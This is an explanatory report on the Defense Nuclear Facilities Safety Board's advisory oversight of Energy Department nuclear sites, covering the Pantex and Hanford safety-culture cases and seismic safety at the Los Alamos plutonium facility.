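# The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and outside safety oversight of the Energy Department's laboratories

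## How the Energy Department regulates itself and what the safety board may do

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) is a small independent US government agency that advises the Secretary of Energy on safety at the sites where the country builds, services and dismantles nuclear weapons and stores the resulting waste. Congress created the board in 1988 and gave it broad powers to investigate and publish its findings, but no power to issue orders. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described it in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) as the only federal agency that independently oversees health and safety protections at these facilities. Everyone else who checks the facilities works for their owner, the Department of Energy (DOE).

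### Owner, contractor and regulator

The Energy Department owns the national laboratories and the weapons plants, but contractors run them. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, about 12,800 people work for Triad National Security, a consortium of the Battelle Memorial Institute, Texas A&M University and the University of California. A different consortium runs the Pantex Plant in Texas, where technicians assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025) describes these arrangements and gives the staffing figure.

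The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within DOE, runs the weapons work. Its Administrator is also a DOE under secretary. NNSA directs eight sites: the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories, four production plants, and a Nevada site for underground experiments. In fiscal year 2023 the NNSA enterprise employed 62,465 people, but only about 2,000 were federal employees, a number Congress limits. Other parts of DOE direct the Department's other sites. The Office of Science oversees ten laboratories, and the Office of Environmental Management cleans up Cold War waste, often on land where NNSA production continues.

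A commercial nuclear power plant has an owner and a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plant, inspects it, and can fine the owner or order a shutdown. At DOE's nuclear sites, the Secretary of Energy fills both roles. DOE writes the main nuclear safety rule (10 CFR Part 830, or "Part 830"), approves each contractor's safety analysis, inspects the work and penalizes violations. This is called self-regulation. The term is slightly unfair, since the federal official and the contractor have different employers and DOE does penalize the companies. But the Department that judges whether a job is safe enough also sets its schedule and pays the company to meet it.

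The case for letting DOE regulate its own safety rests on secrecy and the stockpile. DOE already has engineers with security clearances, and an outside regulator with the power to close a plant could interrupt the supply of warheads. The case against it is mostly historical. GAO, drawing on a 2009 Library of Congress report, traced the board's origin to decades in which production took priority over safety because of the urgency of the nuclear deterrent. As the Cold War waned, and after the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, lawmakers came to doubt that DOE could manage the complex safely without outside oversight. A briefing by a senior DOE official, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), gives a similar but milder account, attributing the law that created the board to growing concern about how well DOE was protecting workers and the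 public.

Congress made the board an adviser rather than a regulator, though it continued to consider outside regulation for a while. In 1997, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, Congress told the board to compare its work with outside regulation, including regulation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The statute still describes the Secretary as "operator and regulator" of the defense nuclear facilities.

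### DOE's own checkers

DOE checks its contractors in several layers. The federal field offices are closest to the work, and most share a site with the facilities they supervise. NNSA's field offices answer to the NNSA Administrator. At headquarters, the Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security (the safety office) writes safety policy and gives technical help, and it answers to the Secretary through the Department's management. It also houses DOE's office for liaison with the board. That office reported directly to the Secretary when DOE set it up in 1991, but by 2020 it reported to an official inside the safety office, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020).

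The Office of Enterprise Assessments is further removed from the work, since it runs no production programme. Its staff inspect how well the sites follow safety and security rules and investigate contractors for violations that can lead to fines. Its director reports to the Secretary's office. The Inspector General is more independent still. The President appoints the Inspector General with the Senate's consent, and the office reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary, who cannot ordinarily stop an audit. But Inspectors General look mainly for fraud, waste and mismanagement, and do not routinely review the engineering of plutonium buildings.

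Apart from the Inspector General, all of these overseers ultimately report to the Secretary, who is also responsible for supplying the military with warheads. Self-regulation also requires staff, and DOE's Office of Environmental Management lost about a third of its federal employees in two years, falling from 1,272 in fiscal 2023 to 856 in fiscal 2025 (Nuclear News 2026, reporting on a GAO audit).

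### How DOE decides what is safe enough

The central document at any DOE nuclear facility is its safety basis. Before a contractor may operate the facility, it must analyze what could go wrong (such as a fire, a spill, an earthquake, or an accidental nuclear chain reaction) and choose controls that prevent the accident or limit the harm. Controls can be hardware, such as a sprinkler system or a filtered exhaust, or rules, such as a cap on how much plutonium may be in a room at once. Once DOE reviews and approves the analysis, the contractor must keep those controls in place. Much of the board's work is reading safety bases and looking for accidents that the contractor missed or controls that would not work.

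DOE also ranks each nuclear facility by how far serious harm from an accident could reach. In hazard category 1, the harm could reach people off the site. In category 2, it could reach beyond the facility but not off the site, and in category 3, it would stay close to the source. The ranking depends largely on the amount and form of radioactive material in the building.

The safety analysis then considers different groups of people separately. The public means people beyond the site boundary. On-site workers include facility workers, who are inside the building, and co-located workers, who work elsewhere on the site and may have nothing to do with the hazard. Analysts usually estimate a co-located worker's dose at 100 meters from the release. At a large, remote site, the nearest member of the public may be miles away, and a plume becomes more dilute as it travels. A building can therefore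 look safe for the public even though an accident there would badly hurt someone in the office next door.

Protection is hardest to calculate for facility workers. The designers of a new plutonium plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire with their own senses and leave before receiving any dose. According to GAO, the board pointed out that DOE's other plutonium designs did not rely on this assumption, and it required a written report and a briefing.

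### What the statute gives the board

The board's powers come from a chapter of the Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. 2286 and following), which the board reprints, as amended, in *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023). The President appoints five civilians who are respected experts in nuclear safety, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to one party, and none may work for DOE or its contractors or have a significant financial relationship with either. Members serve five-year terms, and three make a quorum.

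The board's jurisdiction is limited to "defense nuclear facilities". The term covers production or utilization facilities (roughly, plants that make or use material such as plutonium or enriched uranium) that the Secretary of Energy controls and that operate for national security purposes. It also covers nuclear waste storage facilities under the Secretary's control, unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses them under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act. Congress excluded the Navy's reactor programme, the transport of nuclear explosives and nuclear material, facilities that do no atomic energy defense work, and the plants of the United States Enrichment Corporation.

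The board's jurisdiction covers particular facilities, so a single laboratory can have some buildings inside it and many outside. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for example, GAO noted that the board deals with NNSA and the cleanup office because the Office of Science has no defense nuclear facilities there. The exclusions are also less clear-cut in practice than in writing. Despite the transport exclusion, the board issued a recommendation in January 2024 on how Los Alamos moves radioactive material around its own site, where the contractor had failed to analyze accidents such as a truck going off a cliff.

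The board's functions also exclude the safety of atomic weapons themselves, although it may see any weapons information it needs for its other work. The board may therefore examine whether a ceiling could fall on a warhead while technicians have it open, but NNSA and the laboratories are responsible for whether the warhead's design could let it detonate by accident.

Within its jurisdiction, the board has five functions. It reviews DOE's safety standards and how the sites apply them, investigates events and practices that may endanger health and safety, analyzes design and operating data, reviews new facilities before and during construction, and makes recommendations. Its review of standards allows it to comment on the rules themselves. After DOE proposed to revise Part 830 in 2018, for example, the board responded with Recommendation 2020-1, which set out the requirements it thought DOE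 should keep or adopt. In 2019, Congress added a clause to the board's mission that makes explicit that the people it protects include employees and contractors.

By statute, the Secretary must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, personnel and information that the board considers necessary. The board makes that judgment regardless of the hazard category DOE has given a building. The Secretary may refuse information only to a person who lacks the right clearance or does not need it for their duties. If the board asked in writing, the refusal must also be in writing, and both agencies must report such refusals to the congressional defense committees twice a year. Contractors have a weaker duty, which applies only as far as their contracts provide or they consent. The board may not publish information that other law protects, including deliberative information (the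 drafts and internal advice that precede a decision).

The board can also authorize any member to hold a hearing and subpoena testimony or documents, and a federal court can punish a witness who refuses. It can station staff at a site as resident inspectors, who write weekly reports that the board publishes. It can impose reporting requirements, which are letters that legally oblige the Secretary to supply information by a given date.

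A reporting requirement requires DOE to reply to the board, but not to fix anything. In August 2024 the board sent one about large lithium-ion batteries in the backup power supply of a Nevada building where staff handle nuclear explosives. Fires in such batteries are very hard to put out, and DOE had no requirements for assessing the hazard. The board asked for a briefing on DOE's plans to develop or adopt requirements and to provide guidance. According to DNFSB's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026), DOE responded with an "operating experience summary" for its sites, which is only guidance, and with safety improvements at the building. The board uses this power often. Ten of the 20 letters with technical reports that it sent in fiscal 2024 carried a reporting requirement, according to GAO.

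### One recommendation, from draft to closure

The recommendation is the board's most formal product, and Recommendation 2019-1, on the Pantex plant, shows how the process works. The board had found that Pantex lacked the adequate controls Part 830 requires for some accident scenarios in its nuclear explosive operations, including "falling technician" accidents, in which a technician falls.

The board must first send the Secretary a draft recommendation, with its findings and data, at least 30 days before the final version. The Secretary has 30 days to comment unless the board allows more. Congress added this stage in 2013. The law then requires publication of the final version in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with 30 days for public comment. NNSA commented on the Pantex draft on January 28, 2019, and the board dated the final text February 20. DNFSB's *Recommendation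 2019-1 to the Secretary of Energy* (2019) appeared in the Federal Register on March 19.

The Secretary has 45 days from a recommendation's publication to reply, and the board may extend this by up to another 45. The reply must accept or reject the recommendation, in whole or in part, and DOE must publish it. The NNSA Administrator, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty (2019), accepted Recommendation 2019-1 on the Secretary's behalf on April 16, after 28 days, and her letter appeared in the Federal Register on May 13. DOE then has 90 days to produce an implementation plan, and may take up to 45 more if it explains the delay to Congress. It sent its *Implementation Plan for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2019-1* (2019) on July 16.

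Every step had met its deadline, but the two agencies still disagreed. In a letter of August 22, 2019, the board objected that the plan in effect rejected significant parts of the recommendation DOE had said it accepted. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2019) replied in September that the Department had accepted the recommendation, and pointed to the April letter. The statute provides no further steps at this point. It requires a plan but does not give the board authority to approve or reject one, although an old DOE manual had stated that the board had that authority.

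The board could keep asking in public. It wrote again in October and raised the matter at a public meeting on December 12, where James McConnell, an NNSA official, conceded that the plan needed revision (ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing*, 2019). NNSA sent a revised plan in June 2020, and the board found in a 2020 letter that the new plan addressed its concerns.

DOE is supposed to complete a plan within a year of sending it, or else tell Congress why it has not and when it will. The board closed Recommendation 2019-1 in January 2025, almost six years after issuing it, and even then listed unresolved problems with work on the B61 bomb. The board said in a budget request that NNSA had by then replaced ceilings in rooms where technicians handle nuclear explosives, so that debris was less likely to fall on a weapon, and had added controls against accidental detonation across its weapon programmes.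 The board was asking for funding and had reason to present its work as useful, but the new ceilings are still a fairly concrete result, given that it cannot order such changes.

If the Secretary rejects a recommendation, the board must reaffirm or revise it, and the Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and report them to committees of both houses. This happened with Recommendation 2019-2, which dealt with buildings at Savannah River that handle tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads. The board feared an accident there could give many people dangerous doses. NNSA's Administrator declined the whole recommendation, arguing in part that it would detract from improvements already under way, and the Department of Energy (2020) published its final decision exactly a year after the board had issued the recommendation. Sosson still listed the subject among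 DOE's ongoing nuclear safety priorities in April 2026.

If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, it sends its recommendation to the President as well as the Secretary, and the President decides. Even a recommendation that DOE has accepted can give way to production. If the Secretary concludes that carrying out a recommendation is impracticable for budget reasons, or would affect the ability to meet the year's stockpile requirements, the Secretary must report this in writing to the President and Congress.

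### What the board cannot do

The board cannot write binding safety rules, license facilities, fine anyone or shut anything down. It reviews new buildings, but nothing it does or fails to do in that review may delay or prevent construction. The Energy Secretary may ignore the board but must explain why to Congress and the public, whereas an operator who ignores the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can lose its license.

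How much the board achieves therefore depends on whether its engineers are right, whether DOE listens, and whether anyone in Congress would object if DOE did not. Sometimes advice is enough. The board's staff found cast-iron fittings, which tend to break in earthquakes, in new fire suppression systems at Pantex, and in April 2024 the board advised DOE to warn its other sites. When the staff later asked about other projects, NNSA found the same fittings in the design for the Savannah River plutonium plant, and the contractors removed them before installation. The problem was cheap to fix, and leaving it would have been embarrassing. Neither was true of the Pantex plan, and that dispute took most of a year to settle even though DOE had accepted the recommendation at the start.

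### The size of the board and of its task

The board spent $42.6 million in fiscal 2025 and employed the equivalent of 112 full-time staff, about two-thirds of them technical. The law caps its staff at 130. The White House requested $45 million and 120 staff for fiscal 2027, the same as it had requested for fiscal 2026, for which Congress appropriated $42 million, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House again seeking $45 million for DNFSB* (2026). A House committee has since advanced a bill that would give the board $42 million again.

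The board oversees roughly 100 defense nuclear facilities at ten sites, according to GAO's 2025 count. The board's 2020 figures put the number above 150. Resident inspectors work at five of the sites: Hanford in Washington State, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge with the neighboring Y-12 uranium plant, Pantex and Savannah River. For the other five, which include the Livermore and Sandia laboratories, engineers who are not permanently posted there write monthly reports. DOE typically sends the board more than 3,000 documents a year. Since 2023 the board has also run a formal program for safety allegations, many of which come from DOE's own workers. Only one of the board's five seats has been filled since October 2025.

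The Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* lists a fiscal 2027 request of $53.91 billion for the department, including $32.8 billion for NNSA. Even if Congress granted the full $45 million, the board would cost about 14 cents for every $100 in NNSA's request.

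## The safety culture investigation at Hanford's waste treatment plant

The board's disputes with DOE over Pantex and Savannah River were about physical hazards, such as falling ceilings and escaping tritium, but its best-known investigation examined whether engineers could warn their managers about hazards without damaging their careers. It took place at the Hanford Site in Washington State, which made plutonium for weapons and where DOE now stores up to 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks. Hanford is a cleanup site, not a laboratory, but the case is relevant to the laboratories because DOE responded partly by examining safety culture at its other sites, including Los Alamos.

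### What safety culture is and how an outsider can examine it

DOE defined safety culture in a January 2012 memorandum as the values and behavior that leaders model and members adopt, and that make safe work the overriding priority. Safety culture includes what the nuclear industry calls a safety conscious work environment, in which people feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The industry calls an environment "chilled" when people do not feel free to do so.

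Injury statistics are a poor measure of safety culture. The Hanford Advisory Board (2012), a panel that advises on the cleanup, complained that DOE managers had at first cited low accident and injury rates as proof that the culture was good. A construction site can have few injuries while its designers overlook an error that will matter only years later, when radioactive waste enters the pipes.

At Hanford, the board relied mainly on testimony and documents, while DOE and its contractor relied mainly on interviews and surveys, which accounts for some of their disagreement. Surveys can show how common an opinion is among the workforce, and long interviews can show why people hold it. Putting witnesses under oath makes lying riskier but may also frighten them. Investigators can also trace one technical problem through the files to learn when someone noticed it, whom they told, and how long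 managers took to act. Files are less affected than interviews by mood and hindsight, but they omit problems that nobody wrote down.

### Walter Tamosaitis and the mixing problem

The Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant is meant to turn Hanford's tank waste into glass, which holds the radioactive material in place while it decays. DOE first planned a commercial plant that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would regulate. It ended the contract for that plant in May 2000, took back oversight, and hired Bechtel National to design and build the plant for $4.3 billion. The engineering firm URS became Bechtel's main subcontractor. *Assessment and Recommendations for Improving the Safety and Quality Culture* (Reyes, Diaz and colleagues, 2011), a report by an expert team that Bechtel hired, gave the projected cost as about $12.3 billion.

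Design and construction went on at the same time, so engineers checked many design assumptions only after construction had begun. This made it expensive to act on late objections. In June 2010, Bechtel's senior managers told staff at a meeting that the design phase was largely over and that any further changes would need close scrutiny.

Walter Tamosaitis, a URS engineer, was the project's research and technology manager. He had led a study that identified 28 technical issues with the plant, and the project had closed 27 of them by October 2009, according to *Justice for Hanford Whistleblower Dr. Walter Tamosaitis*, an account by his lawyers at the Sheridan Law Firm. The project was still trying to close the mixing issue in mid-2010. The plant's vessels have to keep the waste stirred because, if heavy particles settle, plutonium can collect at the bottom and flammable hydrogen can build up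 in the sludge.

At a project managers' meeting on July 1, 2010, Tamosaitis questioned whether the vessels would mix the waste adequately and whether the project had technical grounds for closing the issue. The project removed him the next day. EHS Today's *Safety Board Says Hanford Site Has ‘Atmosphere Adverse’ to Safety* (2011) reports his lawyer's claim that he had questioned whether Bechtel had met a contract milestone worth a multimillion-dollar bonus. The project signed off on the mixing issue in August.

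URS kept Tamosaitis on its payroll but gave him no meaningful work for 15 months, his lawyer told ExchangeMonitor (*Hanford Whistleblower Agrees to $4.1 Million Settlement*, 2015). It put him in a basement room with cardboard boxes and plywood for furniture, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hanford nuclear weapons site whistle-blower wins $4.1-million settlement* (2015). Another critic at URS, Donna Busche, who managed environmental and nuclear safety, questioned the project's plans for containing radioactive leaks, according to Government Executive's *Whistleblower at Hanford Nuclear Site Settles for $4.1M* (2015).

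### What the board investigated and found

Tamosaitis wrote to the board on July 16, 2010, and the board opened an investigation eleven days later. Two of its lawyers and a senior engineer led the work, which ran until May 2011. They interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages of documents. In October 2010, the board held a public hearing at Hanford on the plant's safety. Because of what it heard there, the board widened the investigation and took sworn testimony from DOE and contractor staff in closed hearings.

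The board asked whether Tamosaitis's account of the safety culture, if true, pointed to a danger to public health and safety. It left it to others to decide whether URS had illegally retaliated against him. On June 9, 2011, its four sitting members unanimously approved Recommendation 2011-1, *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant*. In it, the board found that a chilled atmosphere existed at the plant and that both DOE and contractor managers suppressed technical dissent.

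The project was already tracking the technical problems that Tamosaitis listed in his letter. The board was more concerned with the effect of his removal on his colleagues. Several witnesses testified that raising issues that could add cost or delay would hurt a person's career. A high-ranking safety expert feared being removed next after refusing to accept managers' technically unsound positions, and a senior DOE official confirmed under oath that the fear was justified. One expert also testified that employees did not use the employee concerns program at DOE's Office of River Protection, the federal office in charge of the tank waste, because they believed the program's staff would bury their complaints.

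The board's main example of suppressed information was a study of "deposition velocity", the speed at which radioactive particles settle out of a plume. If particles settle quickly, fewer of them reach people downwind, and the plant appears to need fewer safety controls. DOE required the project to assume 1.0 centimeter per second. In July 2009, Bechtel found that the correct figure for Hanford was between 0.1 and 0.3, which meant DOE's assumption understated the danger. DOE's Chief of Nuclear Safety and the former manager of its River Protection office testified that nobody had shared the study with them. In the fall of 2010, the Chief of Nuclear Safety hired a consultant, who arrived at the same range.

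The same parameter came up at the October 2010 hearing. A nuclear safety professional, whom the board had asked to testify as an expert, refused to defend DOE's value if it was known to be wrong for Hanford. According to several witnesses, DOE's most senior line managers reprimanded the expert at a debriefing afterward. The witnesses gave different accounts of the exact words but agreed that the managers were hostile. The expert also testified to feeling pressure to change the testimony.

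The board also traced how the project handled a report on plutonium in the tank waste. When the project calculated whether a nuclear chain reaction could start in the plant, it assumed that plutonium oxide particles would be no larger than 10 microns. The report, which the project received in August 2010, found that this assumption was not cautious enough. Nobody on the project acted on it until February 2011. After reviewing it, project staff concluded that they might no longer be able to rule out a chain reaction, and the contractor that runs Hanford's tanks halted work on the affected ones.

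The board recommended that the Secretary take direct control of fixing the plant's safety culture, find out whether other sites had the same weaknesses, and conduct a "non-adversarial review" of Tamosaitis's removal, his treatment since, and their effect on the project.

### What DOE disputed and what it accepted

Within days, Deputy Secretary Daniel Poneman wrote to staff in the cleanup program. He wrote in *DOE Poneman's letter to Hanford employees* that the Department's lawyers had looked into the concerns the board raised after its hearing and concluded that no DOE or contractor employee acted inappropriately. He expected the formal response to point out inaccuracies in the board's report. On June 22, Poneman asked the board for its entire investigative record, including transcripts and interview notes, and offered to work out confidentiality arrangements.

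The board refused. Its chairman, Peter Winokur, replied on June 30 that the board depended on keeping its communications with concerned employees confidential. He enclosed a list of evidence that DOE could already consult, including emails on the project's shared drive and the contractors' own investigations. He also pointed out that DOE's lawyers had accompanied its employees to several of the board's interviews and to one closed hearing. The board later wrote its position into a regulation, *Procedures for Safety Investigations*, reasoning that witnesses will not come forward unless investigators can promise complete confidentiality.

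Secretary Steven Chu sent the formal response on the same day. The Department of Energy (2011) accepted the recommendations to take control of the corrective work and to examine other sites. On the recommendation about Tamosaitis, it offered only to support the Department of Labor's ongoing review of his case. DOE had asked its Inspector General to investigate the alleged retaliation, but the Inspector General declined because of that review.

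DOE rejected much of the board's evidence. It had found no sign that DOE or its contractors knew of a technical report and tried to suppress it. It thought the board might have misunderstood several accounts of how DOE staff had behaved, and it objected that it could not evaluate the allegations without seeing the record. It also relied heavily on its own safety office's *Independent Review of Nuclear Safety Culture at the Hanford Site* (2010). DOE staff had interviewed more than 250 employees for that review and concluded that the fundamentals of a strong safety culture were in place. Most of the employees did not report a chilled environment or a fear of retaliation.

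The board had cited the same review as evidence for its own view. The reviewers had also found that some employees had lost confidence in management's support for safety or feared retaliation, and that these concerns were "not isolated". The board objected that managers had escorted employees to their interviews, which could easily discourage people from criticizing them. DOE lawyers accompanied employees to some of the board's interviews, which raises the same concern. Witnesses probably said less than they knew in both cases, which is a better reason to doubt DOE's reassurance than to doubt the board's criticism.

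On August 12, Winokur wrote to Chu that the board could not easily assess an acceptance that rejected the findings. He gave DOE another 45 days to respond and explained that the third recommendation concerned the lessons of Tamosaitis's treatment, not his legal claim. Chu's second reply, on September 19, was more conciliatory. He called the 2010 review "a snapshot in time" and said that comments from employees and the public had made clear that DOE had more work to do. He also agreed that perceptions of the Tamosaitis case could harm the safety culture regardless of its merits, but he did not concede that anyone had suppressed dissent.

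### Whether the evidence supports the findings

Bechtel hired a team of experts to meet a commitment in Chu's June response, and the team's findings gave DOE and the contractor their best argument against the board. The team's chairman, Luis Reyes, and vice chairman, Nils Diaz, had both held top posts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The team interviewed about 90 people, concentrating on the most controversial areas, and analyzed surveys of more than 2,750 project employees. In November 2011, it reported "no widespread evidence" of a chilled atmosphere or of managers suppressing dissent.

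The team thought important problems had remained unresolved for so long that people took the delay for suppression. Reyes and colleagues also criticized the board. They thought its hearing and its later investigation of possible witness tampering had provoked hostile reactions that damaged its working relationship with DOE and the contractors. But they credited pressure from the board with improving accountability at the plant.

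The team was less independent of the project than its members' careers might suggest. One member had served on a Bechtel team that handled a formal technical dissent, and another had served on a similar panel at the River Protection office. The team looked mainly at the previous 30 months and gave the most weight to current conditions. By the time of its review, Bechtel had trained about 1,600 people in raising and resolving safety issues and had appointed a retired admiral to oversee the safety culture program. A good result in the fall of 2011 is therefore weak evidence about the safety culture in the summer of 2010, when the project removed Tamosaitis.

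The survey results were also less reassuring than the team's headline finding. Office and engineering staff gave the project an average score of 4.04 out of 5 across all the questions. They rated their own willingness to act on unsafe practices at 4.51, but the score for the statement that management suppresses technical dissent was 3.61 (apparently on a scale where higher is better). The survey's analysts flagged three groups as needing improvement on this question: subcontractors, the nuclear safety and plant engineering department, and the safety, quality and operations department. Many of the plant's technical safety objections would have come from the two departments. The average for the whole workforce can still be high if only the people whose job is to object feel unable to do so.

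The lowest score, 2.39, was for how long the project took to resolve issues. The team observed that resolving a significant issue required "persistent advocacy and endurance", and that the slow process discouraged some people from raising issues. This is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that raising issues was not a problem. The team attributed much of the tension at the plant to the management and performance of the environmental and nuclear safety organization, which Busche ran. It may have been right about how she and her colleagues managed the department. But we should expect some friction around a department whose work can delay construction, and surveys and interviews cannot easily show whether tension comes from poor management or unwelcome advice.

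A similar disagreement had occurred at the plant six years earlier. In late 2004, DOE investigators interviewed 117 construction workers and concluded that fear of retaliation was discouraging people from reporting safety and medical problems. An outside consultant then examined the allegations and found isolated cases of inappropriate behavior but no systematic retaliation. Reyes and colleagues report both findings in their history of the project.

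The board's investigation could not establish how common the fear was, because it began with a complaint and its 45 witnesses were not a random sample of the workforce. Yet the board described the plant's "prevailing" safety culture as flawed, a claim about the whole project. The board also had a good reason to withhold the full record, which was to protect witnesses, but this meant that nobody outside the board could check it and that DOE could not test some of the most serious allegations against its own managers.

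The deposition velocity example is also weaker evidence than the word "suppress" implies. Two senior officials testified that they had not seen the 2009 study, while the expert witness testified that DOE was fully aware of it. Both accounts can be true if lower-level staff in the Department knew about the study and did not pass it on. That would be a serious failure, but it would not show that anyone decided to hide the result. Neglect could also explain the six-month delay in reviewing the plutonium report.

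The evidence about how managers treated particular people is stronger. The project removed Tamosaitis the day after he objected, and even Bechtel's experts faulted management for not promptly explaining why. Several witnesses confirmed the reprimand after the hearing. There is good reason to believe safety specialists at the plant saw colleagues suffer for disagreeing with managers, but much less evidence that most of the workforce shared the fear.

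More than a year after the project closed the mixing issue, Reyes and colleagues still listed mixing among the significant safety problems that managers had not resolved in time. They noted that the project had formed a dedicated team to work on it. According to the construction magazine ENR, Tamosaitis eventually convinced federal officials that the plant had major flaws, and work on the plant stopped in 2012.

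### DOE's later reviews and what reached the laboratories

DOE's safety office returned to the plant between September and December 2011 with a more rigorous method. Its briefing, *Assessment of the Nuclear Safety Culture and Management of Nuclear Safety Concerns* (2012), describes a Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure that combined surveys, focus groups and standardized interviews. Outside specialists in safety culture also reviewed the plant, according to the Department of Energy's *Independent Oversight Assessment, Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2012). The reviewers reported no fear of retaliation at the River Protection office but found its staff reluctant to challenge management decisions openly.

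The review also examined whether perceptions of "an event that occurred in 2010" were affecting people's willingness to raise concerns. It came no closer than that to addressing the board's third recommendation. This time DOE did not dispute the findings. Poneman accepted them in February 2012, and the board asked DOE to revise its implementation plan to reflect them.

DOE then had to find out whether other sites had similar problems. Its 2012 internal study found that most employees understood safety culture narrowly, as industrial safety. According to the Northwest News Network (2012), the study also found that some senior managers did not think they were directly responsible for safety, and that some staff feared retaliation if they raised concerns. These results are awkward for DOE's original position because they came from its own study and concerned the Department as well as its contractors.

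The work reached Los Alamos in January 2012, when the Energy Department's safety office collected data there for an independent assessment of the Chemistry and Metallurgy Research Replacement project, which was to build new laboratory facilities at the site. The department said it wanted to learn about the state of the project's safety culture. Because the assessment covered only that construction project, it could not establish how freely people spoke up across the rest of Los Alamos.

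DOE also had sites assess themselves. Its list of letters on the case, *Recommendation 2011-1, Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant*, shows that in October 2013 NNSA sent the board self-assessments by its federal and contractor organizations. The Hanford case affected NNSA's weapons laboratories mainly through these self-assessments. The Office of Science, which runs most of the civilian laboratories, sent reports only for its defense nuclear facilities. NNSA and the Office of Science later had to submit plans for sustaining improvements.

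Self-assessment was the weak part of the program. GAO's *Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening* (2016) compared the methods DOE had used to judge how freely people could raise concerns. GAO considered the independent reviews sound and consistent, and those reviews had found problems. Many contractor self-assessments used flawed and inconsistent methods and overstated how open the environment was, and some had low response rates. A favorable self-assessment, from a laboratory or anywhere else, was therefore not good evidence that staff felt free to speak, though GAO's criticism does not establish that any particular laboratory had a chilled environment.

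### Closing the recommendation and settling the lawsuit

Hanford's culture changed slowly, even as DOE carried out its plan. In 2014, DOE published a follow-up review of the plant. According to ExchangeMonitor, federal staff at the River Protection office, whose job was to check the contractor's work, still said they could not openly challenge management decisions. They also questioned whether DOE's new way of managing the project had weakened the office's independence and oversight.

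By July 2015, DOE had carried out nearly all its commitments, according to the board's comments in *DOE Nearly Done With Commitments on Hanford Plant Safety Culture* (Dillon and Schneidmiller, 2015). The board scheduled another hearing near Hanford for that August. DOE lists no letters on the case from 2016 through 2018. The board closed the recommendation on July 30, 2019, eight years after issuing it. Chairman Bruce Hamilton wrote that DOE had "adequately addressed the underlying causes" of the board's concerns, ExchangeMonitor reported.

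Most of the commitments were for activities such as training managers, holding meetings, surveying staff and writing plans. Completing them showed that DOE had made an effort, but not that an engineer whose objection would be expensive to address would now get a fair hearing. The independent reviews came closer to testing that, and the 2014 review still found reluctance among the federal staff. Those results are too old to show how people at Hanford would answer today.

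URS laid Tamosaitis off in 2013, during his five-year legal fight with the company. A federal court dismissed his case, but an appeals court reversed the dismissal in November 2014, and the lower court scheduled the trial for July 2016. On August 12, 2015, he settled for $4.1 million with AECOM, which had bought URS. The Portland Press Herald (2015) described the sum as among the largest known legal damages for a whistleblower in DOE's nuclear cleanup program. AECOM admitted no wrongdoing, according to Type Investigations (2015). Because the parties settled before trial, no jury decided whether URS had punished Tamosaitis for raising safety concerns.

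## The plutonium facility at Los Alamos

For two decades, the board has pressed DOE about a single building at Los Alamos, Plutonium Facility 4 (PF-4), a two-story structure from the late 1970s. It is the only DOE facility that can process large quantities of plutonium in many forms. Technicians there cast and machine pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear warheads. They also make power sources from plutonium-238, an isotope whose heat is useful on spacecraft. They do most of the dangerous work in gloveboxes, sealed cabinets that workers reach into through built-in gloves.

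The main danger to the public is an earthquake followed by a fire. The shaking could topple gloveboxes and spill plutonium, and hot air from the fire could carry fine particles outside, where people would inhale them. The main danger to workers is criticality, an accidental nuclear chain reaction. It can start when too much plutonium is in one place, or when nearby water or plastic slows the neutrons it emits. The reaction releases a burst of radiation that can kill anyone close by, though the plutonium does not explode like a bomb. At least 60 such accidents have happened worldwide, causing 21 deaths, according to *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017), a Center for Public Integrity news investigation. Three of the dead worked at Los Alamos, and the last died in 1958.

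### The 2009 seismic recommendation

DOE judges whether a building protects the public well enough by comparing the estimated dose to a person off the site with a guideline of 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose). In December 2008, NNSA's Los Alamos office approved a new safety analysis for PF-4. The estimated dose from a large fire after an earthquake was more than 100 times the guideline, even after accounting for the building's existing protection. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Plutonium Facility Seismic Safety* (2009), better known as Recommendation 2009-2, gives only this ratio, which implies a dose above 2,500 rem. Inhaled plutonium would deliver most of that dose over decades, so it is not comparable to the same dose received all at once.

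NNSA had approved the analysis because it expected future upgrades to solve the problem. The laboratory would reinforce the stands under the gloveboxes most likely to start a fire, such as those containing furnaces. The board objected that the work was years away and would not be enough, because a furnace could tip over inside a glovebox that stayed upright, or a fire could start elsewhere in the room. The board asked DOE to reduce the danger immediately, suggesting limits on how much plutonium the building held, and then to adopt a strategy it could defend.

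The board preferred active confinement ventilation as the long-term remedy. In such a system, fans keep the air pressure inside a building lower than outside, so that air leaks in rather than out, and filters clean the air that does leave. With passive confinement, DOE relies on the walls and doors to keep radioactive particles in. PF-4 has fans and filters, but DOE could not count on them to work after a severe earthquake.

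DOE had promised the board an evaluation of PF-4's ventilation by December 2006, but more than two years later the board (2009) complained that it had still not received one. DOE later wrote that the contractor had completed the evaluation in 2006. In June 2009, the NNSA Administrator refused some of the ventilation upgrades because they were not required by the safety strategy, which the board then criticized in its recommendation.

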